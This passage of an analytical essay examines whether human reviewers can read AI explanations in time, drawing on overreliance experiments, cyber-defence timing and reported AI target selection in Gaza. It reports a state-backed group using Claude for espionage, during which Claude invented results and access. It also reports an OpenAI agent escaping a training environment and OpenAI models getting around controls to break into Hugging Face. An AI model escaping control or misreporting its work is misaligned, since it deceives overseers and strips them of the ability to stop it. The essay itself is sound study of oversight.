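People often skip explanations even without a deadline. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people recruited online. Each participant predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, using data such as grades and debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the AI's suggestion came with no explanation or with one given as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

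Some of the explanations contained a hidden test, an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants given these explanations, 87 per cent missed the instruction. Across the whole experiment, participants made about 45 per cent of their final choices in less than five seconds. The median time was 5.9 seconds, enough to read about 23 words.

The 87 per cent figure overstates how little people read in general. The hidden test came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, and many may have seen no reason to read further. This is still a problem for military review because the operator and the machine may have made the same mistake. If an officer already thinks a track is hostile and the machine agrees, the officer may never reach the line that mentions a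 civil transponder code.

Participants took 1.9 times as long over their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a chart and four times as long with text, although all three formats gave the same information. The text also made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, but it did not help those with no experience of AI judge when to switch. Among these participants, 77 per cent switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 73 per cent switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. Experienced users distinguished the two situations better, at 51 and 37 per cent.

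Participants were right in 65.5 per cent of cases without the AI and 72.3 per cent with it. The AI was right in 73 per cent, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer an account that fits many of these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right. A person can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the answer, or accept the answer unchecked, which takes almost no effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

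In many earlier experiments, reading the AI's explanation saved people little work. In one reading-comprehension task, for example, it took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. When explanations saved so little effort, many people accepted the AI's answer without checking it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. Mazes suit this test because checking a proposed route for walls is much easier than finding a way out. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value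 on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty and pay but not the time limit. A deadline adds another condition, because a check has to fit into the time left as well as take less effort than the task:

time to check < time to do the task alone, and time to check ≤ time left

Suppose that working out an aircraft's identity from the raw data takes 60 seconds, and that the machine is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. With a long explanation, the officer needs 45 seconds to check the machine's answer. With a short one that points to a single decisive reading, the check takes 12 seconds. Either check exposes three-quarters of the errors. If there is no deadline and the officer always checks, both explanations reduce the number of errors accepted from 20 to five:

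errors accepted = 20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5

If the officer has 30 seconds, the long explanation no longer helps, although checking it is still faster than doing the task. An officer who accepts whatever there is no time to check will accept all 20 errors with the long explanation and still five with the short one. If the officer has only ten seconds, neither explanation helps.

This account may explain why students in the vehicle experiments were faster when they saw more of the reasoning, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The charts showed the results of the arithmetic, so students could more easily see why the Recommender suggested a particular vehicle. To find an error, they still had to compare each symbol on the map with the chart. A display that marked conditions missing from the calculation would have made checking easier, but a program that could find its own omissions would presumably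 have corrected them. A second, independent program might be able to find them.

The evidence on incentives is less consistent. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes, and participants in Loft and colleagues' study rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. But the students in Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues' study did not ask for more reasoning when the stakes rose. When Haduong and Smith's participants could lose money, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement and 10 per cent longer on the AI's advice, but their accuracy changed little. Greater effort can help in a maze, where a careful person can find the answer, but it helps less with a hotel review that offers almost no reliable clues. Military identification can resemble either task, depending on whether the crew has access to evidence that could settle the question.

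Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before the AI's answer appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but made people accept less of the correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A forced wait uses part of the decision window, so it suits a queue of targets better than an incoming missile.

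### Reasons written by language models

Language models can argue persuasively for almost any answer, and several recent experiments have looked at how people respond. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares a bare prediction with three kinds of written explanation. The kind of explanation changed how much people relied on the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they were best at telling the two apart when they saw only the prediction.

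The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower to respond, though response times varied widely and the differences between the groups accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation. The explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers began timing responses only once the last word was on the screen. An operator with a deadline would also lose the time the text took to appear.

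*PaperTrail* (2026) presents a tool that cites evidence for each claim in a language model's answers about research papers, so that readers can check them. More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time as an obstacle to using it properly, and the system's slow responses made the problem worse. One participant reported that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint" and checked less than usual. These are self-reports, and the experiment had no comparison group with more time, but they suggest that links to evidence are of limited use to readers who have no time to open them.

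### From students to crews

Some experiments come closer to professional work. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made estimates with an AI's help, both under time pressure and without it. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of about 0.5, calculated from the published test). The measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad, so the rise does not by itself mean that participants made more mistakes.

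Practice may reduce the time that explanations add. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They took longer when the AI explained its suggestions, partly because the researchers required them to engage with the explanations. The researchers thought this extra time might largely disappear as users became fluent. One participant saved time by looking only at the passages the AI had flagged, but this method would have missed every awakening the AI had overlooked.

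*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) used a task that looks more military, a computer game in which 26 people each commanded a carrier group and divided five aircraft between attack and defence. Two AI advisers, one for each role, made recommendations every minute, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Half of the players also saw each adviser's confidence level. The score depended on many decisions, and after a bad game players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed a part of their strategy that had little to do with the loss.

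Crews may have the same difficulty learning when to trust a machine's reasons. Students in the vehicle experiments found out after each mission whether the Recommender had been right. A targeting officer may wait weeks for a damage assessment or never receive one, so experience may not correct the officer's trust in the system. But the players in Parakh and Feigh's game were not trained officers, and groups of 13 are large enough to reveal only a large effect of confidence scores.

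The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often a crew would accept a wrong recommendation, because laboratory and military conditions differ in ways that could raise or lower the rate. The advice in the experiments was wrong in 20 to 50 per cent of cases, partly because researchers need enough errors to count. A military system may make mistakes much less often, and people who rarely see an error are likely to look for one less carefully. The participants risked a few dollars, and someone who does online tasks for pay can earn more per hour by reading less. Trained crews know their equipment and have colleagues to ask, but they also have to follow several tracks at once and may fear for their lives. The finding that people tend to check less when they are short of time is more likely to apply to crews, since it appeared with puzzles, reviews and medical images.

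Training may change what people do under stress. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, although they communicated less well and later remembered less of the case. A crew that had practised checking a machine's reasons as a fixed step, such as reading out the altitude twice before firing, might therefore be more likely to do so in a real engagement. The content of the drill matters, because the Patriot crews' drills had taught them to trust the system and fire early.

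## 2016 to 2026: cyber operations faster than a person can read

Even in the hardest of the vehicle experiments, participants had 12 seconds to consider the machine's advice. On a computer network, people often have no time. Two machines in the same building can exchange a message and a reply in under a millisecond. An exchange across an ocean takes about a tenth of a second, in which an average reader gets through less than half a word, so nobody can read a rationale before each step. People can only set limits beforehand, stop the process while it runs, or review it afterwards.

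### A contest without people

On 4 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest in Las Vegas that only machines could enter. More than 100 teams had registered, and DARPA had cut them to seven after the first year, according to the computing association USENIX (2018). Each finalist built a system that had to attack and defend software by itself, finding and repairing flaws. The prizes came to nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). After auditing the scores, DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, a Pittsburgh team's system, had come first. Mayhem became the first machine invited to the human tournament at DEF CON, a hackers' convention.

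The teams had made all their decisions before the contest started, so nobody could read a system's reasons for a repair and reject it during the contest, even though a repair can slow a program down or break it. People could study the reasons later, and DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* lists a detailed public recording of the machines' play as one of the aims.

The contest proved that software could complete the whole cycle alone. It is weaker evidence that this would be safe, because a bad repair in the contest lost a team points, but on a military network it might cut a unit off from its orders.

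Many repairs can also wait until someone has read the reasons for them. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, blamed decades of delayed maintenance for leaving them in "potential peril". An engineer who repairs a flaw in a quiet week has time to read why the software recommends the change. If an intruder finds the flaw first, the same repair becomes an emergency. Part of the time pressure in network defence therefore comes from choosing to delay repairs, even though the intruder seems to set the pace.

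### Milliseconds, minutes and days

Decisions in network operations take very different amounts of time. The table gives rough times for three of them and how much an average reader could read in that time if nothing else needed attention.

| Action | Time available | Reading | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a connection | A tenth of a second or less | Less than a word | Set the rule beforehand and check the log afterwards |
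| Disconnecting a machine | Five minutes | 1,200 words | Read a short rationale first, if the alert arrives at once |
| Planning an offensive operation | Days | 114,000 words in eight hours | Read, check and consult others |

If a badly written rule has blocked thousands of legitimate messages, an engineer can still use the recorded reasons afterwards to find which rule to change. Planners, by contrast, have time to read almost anything beforehand, unless their commander decides otherwise. The hardest cases are those taking minutes, because a person might or might not have time to read the reasons.

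### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another machine on it. Among the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the shortest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies a fall from about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

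An average reader could get through 6,900 words in 29 minutes, but the defender does not have all of that time:

decision window = breakout time − time to detect − time to disconnect

If the alert comes after ten minutes and disconnecting the machine takes one, 18 minutes remain for reading. In the 27-second case there was probably no time to read at all. Disconnecting a machine after the breakout can still limit the damage, though the defender then has at least two machines to find.

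CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, and its figures cover only those it saw criminals carry out. A spy who wants to stay unnoticed may move more slowly, which would give the defender more time to read but fewer signs that anything is wrong.

### Waiting in the queue

An analyst who monitors a network rarely has just one alert to consider. Alerts arrive in a queue, and each one also uses up part of its decision window while it waits. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

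average wait = average review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

Suppose one analyst receives 18 alerts an hour and spends an average of three minutes on each. The analyst is busy 90 per cent of the time, and an alert waits an average of 27 minutes before the analyst looks at it. The wait and the review together take an average of 30 minutes, slightly longer than the average breakout.

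If the software adds a 60-word rationale to each alert, the analyst needs 15 seconds to read it. If reading it saves no time elsewhere, the analyst is busy 97.5 per cent of the time. The average wait eventually rises to just over two hours, because the time spent reading each rationale also delays the alerts waiting behind it.

If a clearer display cut review time by about 10 per cent, as it did in the Australian vehicle experiment, the same formula gives an average wait of less than 12 minutes, down from 27. But the students in that experiment were no better at rejecting wrong advice, so an analyst might clear the queue sooner and miss just as many intruders.

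Written explanations may instead slow people down, as they did in the experiment on student drop-outs. This analyst's queue would keep growing if the average review took more than three minutes and 20 seconds. A language model's summary would need to replace other reading, such as pages of log entries, and the analyst would then depend on the model to include whatever mattered.

Software can also sort the queue so that the most urgent alerts come first, which helps if the sorting is right. But an intrusion that the software ranks low will wait longest, and operators may not read the software's reasons for flagging it, however good, until the intruder has moved on.

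### When to act without a reader

Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led US Army Cyber Command, argued in 2023 that if aircraft can fly and land on autopilot, automating a network is "not scary" (Demarest, 2023, *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*). The comparison is fair for routine work but less convincing during an attack, because an attacker may try to deceive the automated system, a problem that weather does not pose for an autopilot.

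Some invented figures show why the answer depends on the machine at risk. Suppose that one alert in five is a real intrusion, and that an intrusion that spreads costs 100 units. Wrongly disconnecting an office laptop costs one unit, and wrongly disconnecting a server that schedules fuel deliveries costs 50. An analyst who reads the rationale and checks it takes ten minutes and always gets the answer right, but 30 per cent of real intrusions spread in the meantime. The average cost per alert is then:

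laptop, disconnected automatically = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

server, disconnected automatically = 0.8 × 50 = 40

either machine, after an analyst has checked = 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

The network's owner should disconnect the laptop at once and apologise if the alert was false. For the server, the owner should wait for the analyst. If every intrusion spread within 27 seconds, the loss from waiting would rise to 20, still less than 40, but the analyst's work would then only prevent a mistaken disconnection.

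The owner can make these choices months ahead and write them into the software as limits. Someone then has time to read the reasons for each limit, though not for each use of it. The limits can become outdated, for example if a unit moves its fuel schedule onto what the software still lists as an ordinary laptop.

### People in an AI-run campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group was running largely through Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second.

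People chose the targets and then approved the main steps: the move from examining a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, people spent two to ten minutes reviewing findings and approving the next step, compared with one to four hours of work by Claude. In another, people spent five to twenty minutes and Claude spent two to six hours.

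Two to ten minutes is enough to read about 480 to 2,400 words. That will cover a summary, but not a description of every operation. At four words a second:

reading time ÷ running time = operations per second × words per operation ÷ 4

If software performs two operations a second and writes ten words about each, a person would need five hours to read about one hour of activity. The person could keep up only if the software slowed to one operation every two and a half seconds.

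Even someone who read everything might not have realized what was going on. The group split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. If asked the reason for a single step, Claude might well have said it was part of a test. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the campaign, and a reader would have needed to see many steps together to notice it.

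The summaries were also unreliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including access it did not have. The group therefore had to check its claims, which takes longer than reading them.

Anthropic could see only what happened on its own systems, and its timings are estimates. The spies also had no obvious reason to worry about bystanders, so a lawful military force would probably need longer than they did. But that force's defenders will still face opponents who work at this pace.

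### What commanders allowed in 2026

US Cyber Command, which directs the military's network operations, wants to operate faster. In June 2026 its commander told the Senate that it was using AI for purposes from detection to command and control, "generating greater speed and scale" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command's funding request for its main AI effort rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year. The command justified the request by saying that operators must respond to threats faster than people can alone.

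Its officers still rule out removing people altogether. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then the command's chief AI officer, said it would never release a tool with no human in the loop, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Asked whether AI might strike civilian systems by mistake, he said planners already know about a country's hospitals and schools and would test that a model avoids them. This would set the limit before the operation, when people have time to read. It works as long as the list of protected sites is complete and the model can recognise them.

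In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that all its AI agents' work had a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that soldiers watch the agents do routine tasks, that each team of agents checks in with a human team every day, and that a board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. The Army has also planned an entire network-defence team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

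Eubank added that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in covers about three months of an officer's work. Much like the spies in Anthropic's account, the people at the check-in can ask about a few decisions and read a summary of the rest.

Such speed also makes review seem longer to a planner. A week of review adds about 4 per cent to six months of preparation, but it makes up more than three-quarters of the schedule when preparation takes two days. Commanders will then be tempted to shorten the review, even though the target is no more urgent. Eubank was talking about how fast the agents work, and speed alone does not show whether the officer would have reached the same answers.

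### Stopping instead of reading

A person who can't follow a machine's reasons well enough to approve an action properly may still be able to stop it, since a doubt is enough reason to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company combines isolated test environments, monitoring and incident response plans. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one part of this approach, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

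An agent that carries out two operations a second completes 70 in 35 seconds. The fastest intruder that CrowdStrike recorded would have reached a second machine eight seconds before that time was up. A halt also does not undo harm already done, so it protects best against harm that builds up slowly.

In practice, the 35 seconds may be the shortest part of the delay:

operations before the stop = rate × (time to alert + time to decide + time to halt)

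On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a training environment and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

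At two operations a second, an agent would complete more than 19,000 in that time, but only 70 during a halt that took 35 seconds. The employee who acknowledged the alert had more than two hours left, enough to read 34,000 words, so reading speed was not the problem. A better rationale in the alert, such as one line stating that the agent was online and still running, might have prompted a quicker decision.

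Halting suits OpenAI's situation because pausing a training run mainly costs money. But a defender who halts the software protecting a network may leave the network open to attack, and an intruder who learned how to trigger the halt could switch off the defence. An agent may also be hard to reach. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a single switch is enough, since large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them.

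### Mistaking who is responsible

A connection can be blocked without knowing who is at the other end, but striking back requires identifying the intruder, and a quick identification is often wrong. Rudd told the Senate that foreign intruders frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Software that retaliated against the apparent source could therefore attack a company in its own country, even though its rationale, "the intrusion came from this address", would be true.

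Speed and skill are not reliable signs of a hostile state either. According to Stan, several OpenAI models got around their controls in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A defender who assumed only a government could have carried out such an intrusion would have blamed the wrong party. Anthropic needed ten days to map the full extent of the 2025 campaign, even though it had records of its own model's activity.

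The danger grows if both sides automate their replies. If each system treats the other's response as a new attack and answers within a tenth of a second, the two could exchange 1,800 responses in the three minutes that OpenAI's employee took to acknowledge an alert. The first person to read the log would find each response accurately explained as a reply to the other side's previous one, and would have to go back to the first entry to learn whether there had been an attack at all. Commanders can prevent this by allowing software to block and disconnect on its own network but requiring a person's approval for anything that affects another network. A decision to strike back can usually wait hours or days, long enough to read the evidence and ask another agency whether it agrees.

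## From 2023: reported twenty-second reviews of targets in Gaza

In April 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer, identified as "B.", described spending about 20 seconds on each person whom a computer program had marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the person was male. He was not responding to an incoming missile. His account appears in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

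### What the systems produced

The officers described a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. Lavender used data about known militants to find other people with similar characteristics. People familiar with it told The Washington Post in 2024 that a score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number or address. According to an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Lavender also reportedly supplied suspects' phone numbers and home addresses.

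A second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommended buildings and other sites. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, reported former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new system produced 100 a day. That is 730 times the earlier rate, so examining every target as thoroughly as before would have taken 730 times as many hours of analysts' work. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

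A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of people already marked as targets and alerted an officer when a target seemed to have come home. The campaign group Human Rights Watch confirmed in 2024 that the military uses a tool with this function.

### From a score to a strike

In the officers' account, someone first chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. Four of the six said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. The number changed with the threshold. B. said that on days without enough high scores, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

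About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen a name. Officers still confirmed that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman's name was probably a mistake.

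Officers then entered the names in the tracking software. When it signalled that a man was at home, they compared the estimated number of civilians in the house with a fixed limit, reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior militant. If the estimate was within the limit, the air force could bomb the house.

The 20 seconds therefore covered only one step in arranging a strike, and the whole process took longer. But none of the later steps the officers described included another check of whether the man was a militant.

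### How good the evidence is

The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work and said he did "dozens" of these checks a day. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same interviews, attributes this remark and another of B.'s to two different officers, which makes the testimony look broader than it was. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later wrote that "intelligence officers", in the plural, had admitted to 20-second checks.

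Other reporting supports the claim that some reviews were very brief, but not that 20 seconds was typical. The Washington Post found that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Two people told the newspaper that at the start of the war the military cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Another said that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male.

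*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports on a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers accepted a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three officers, being listed by Lavender was enough.

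These newspapers also relied largely on anonymous sources, and some may have spoken to the same people as Abraham. His sources' accounts are not fully consistent. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists at about the end of that period. It is therefore unclear how many people died after a 20-second review. The 37,000 were potential targets, and nobody has published a count of how many the army reviewed or attacked.

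RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the London defence institute, said nobody could fully judge the reports without access to the software, and Sylvia (2025) wrote that the Israeli military had still not granted it. Both nevertheless concluded from the available evidence that the military had used AI more to speed up targeting than to refine it. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague also raises the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions, according to The Washington Post.

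### The military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF's directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

A fuller statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, calls it "completely false" that the two systems select targets autonomously. According to the statement, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. When the Gospel suggests a site, the analyst must examine the suggestion's basis and sources. An operational commander, not the analyst, then weighs that particular strike's military advantage against the expected harm to civilians and decides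 whether to strike. Neither tool can be the only basis for a target, however accurate the tool is. The military argues that the tools reduce mistakes because they bring the analyst more of the relevant intelligence.

Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That safeguard could work only if the superiors knew where a recommendation came from, but former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between algorithms and human sources.

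The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. Unit 8200 is the signals-intelligence unit that reportedly developed Lavender, and Human Rights Watch believes the software was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The lecturer also said people made the final decisions.

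In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. B.'s account supports this view: he describes a program that worked much as expected and an army that knowingly accepted the program's errors.

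### The arithmetic of 37,000 names

At the average reading rate, a person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. B. may have had time to read fewer, because he spoke of recognising a man by his voice and might have spent most of the 20 seconds listening.

The table shows how long reviewing 37,000 names would take at different speeds. The last column assumes 100 reviewers working eight hours a day. The Washington Post reported that the military's target centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, so 100 reviewers would be about a third of its staff.

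| Time per name | Words an average reader can read | Total time | Time for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80 | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 720 | 1,850 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 6,167 hours | 7.7 days |
| 5 hours | 72,000 | 185,000 hours | 231 days |

Investigating each name for five hours would have kept these 100 reviewers busy for more than seven months. They could have given each name a ten-minute review within about a week, and the army could have started with the people it most wanted to attack. B.'s three dozen checks a day take 12 minutes at 20 seconds each. Ten-minute checks would take him six hours, which would also fit into a shift if he had few other duties.

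If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each name would find one mistake every 100 minutes on average, assuming the review always caught them.

The true number could have been higher. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The sample also gives little information about the names Lavender added when officers lowered the threshold, because the evidence against those people was weaker.

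Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to the Guardian. Even if a Lavender list of 37,000 people had included all 30,000 members, the other 7,000, or 19 per cent of the list, would not have belonged to the wing. Some of them may have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low. But a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its data on "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

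### Who set the pace

Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023. The air force had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and intelligence officers had to find new ones. Five officers told the New York Times that many of them were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

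The army largely chose this tempo. These officers lowered the threshold or added names when there was too little to attack, whereas a defender whose enemy sets the pace has less to do on quiet days. E. said that the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly because it wanted to save bombs.

One officer defended the short reviews by saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". The military had reasons to hurry. When it loosened its rules on 7 October, militants were still fighting inside Israel and Israeli leaders feared an invasion from Lebanon. A rocket crew may disappear minutes after firing, and a militant who survives one night may kill soldiers the next day. Supporters of the technology also argue that finding targets faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties.

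But the argument that targets are fleeting applies much better to a man's location than to his membership of an armed group. He may leave his house within minutes, but his membership changes slowly, and an analyst can examine it before he comes home. Officers put hundreds of names from Lavender into the tracking system and then waited. They could have used that time to review the names again, leaving only the final check of each man's location to be done quickly.

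That final check was often missing. One of Abraham's sources described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. When the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he and his family had moved elsewhere, and two other families were in the building. Those seven hours were long enough for 42 ten-minute reviews. Kingsley reports that a strike on a money changer in November 2023 also came seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women. Eight officers said that several hours commonly passed between assessing the risk to civilians and striking.

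### What an explanation could have changed

The analysts apparently had access to some reasons, since The Washington Post reports that an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction. But officers who worked as B. described did not have to open it, and they were told to treat Lavender's choice essentially as an order. A source who worked in the target centre said his unit was judged by the number of targets it produced. A better explanation would have made little difference to an officer who did not have to read it and had good reason not to reject the name.

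Confirming the target's sex also removed only a few of the errors. Suppose 100 people are marked as targets, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women and leaves eight errors among 98 men, so the error rate falls from 10 to about 8 per cent.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An explanation such as "this phone contacted two known militants and joined a Hamas chat group" takes about three seconds to read. It could be accurate and still lead to the death of the wrong man, because it describes the phone's previous user. If the officer was already listening to the target's voice, a recording of the militant's earlier calls might have been more useful. Comparing the two voices would take a few more seconds and could expose this mistake, if the military had a recording and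 the officer was free to reject the name.

More time for human judgement would not have solved every problem. B., who had lost people himself, trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An angry reviewer might read a full explanation and approve the strike anyway. The officers also had little chance to learn from mistakes, because the army reportedly stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed the right person.

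The machine's reasons could have had more influence when officers changed the threshold, since that one decision affected thousands of people. Analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name in a new sample of 300, which would have taken 50 hours and shown how many police officers and civil defence workers the lower threshold had added.

### The data behind the scores

Human Rights Watch doubts that explanations could make such scores reliable. It concluded from the 2023 lecture that the software uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program learns from examples of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has established. The program has no confirmed civilians to learn from, and the unlabelled set can include both undiscovered militants and innocent people. Outsiders know little for certain, however, and the Lieber Institute describes Lavender's training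 as supervised learning, a different method that uses labelled data.

Human Rights Watch also argues that the program develops its own criteria for suspicion from biased and incomplete data, and that these criteria have no basis in the law of war. People may change phones or addresses often because they are fleeing. An officer who reads "changed address three times" learns a fact that fits a displaced family as well as a militant. Human Rights Watch adds that a phone's location is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building. Six officers told the New York Times that the military's databases sometimes contained outdated information.

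The estimates of how many civilians were in a building had similar weaknesses. Officers typically assumed that its residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the area:

estimated residents = residents before the war × share of people still in the area

If a house had 12 residents before the war and phone signals suggest that a quarter of the area's population remains, the estimate is three. The house may contain all 12 and another family sheltering there. Young children have no phones, and power cuts make the estimate worse because a phone without power looks like a person who has left.

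A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit's software showed a green light when estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, which was low enough for a commander to consider bombing. A commander can read a green light in under a second, but it doesn't show the assumptions behind the estimate. A line such as "estimated from phones across the district; nobody has checked this building" takes about three seconds to read and shows what is missing. Checking the building would then have meant phoning the residents, which the soldier thought would have been more accurate but much slower.

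## 2024 to 2026: the Maven system and the strikes on Iran

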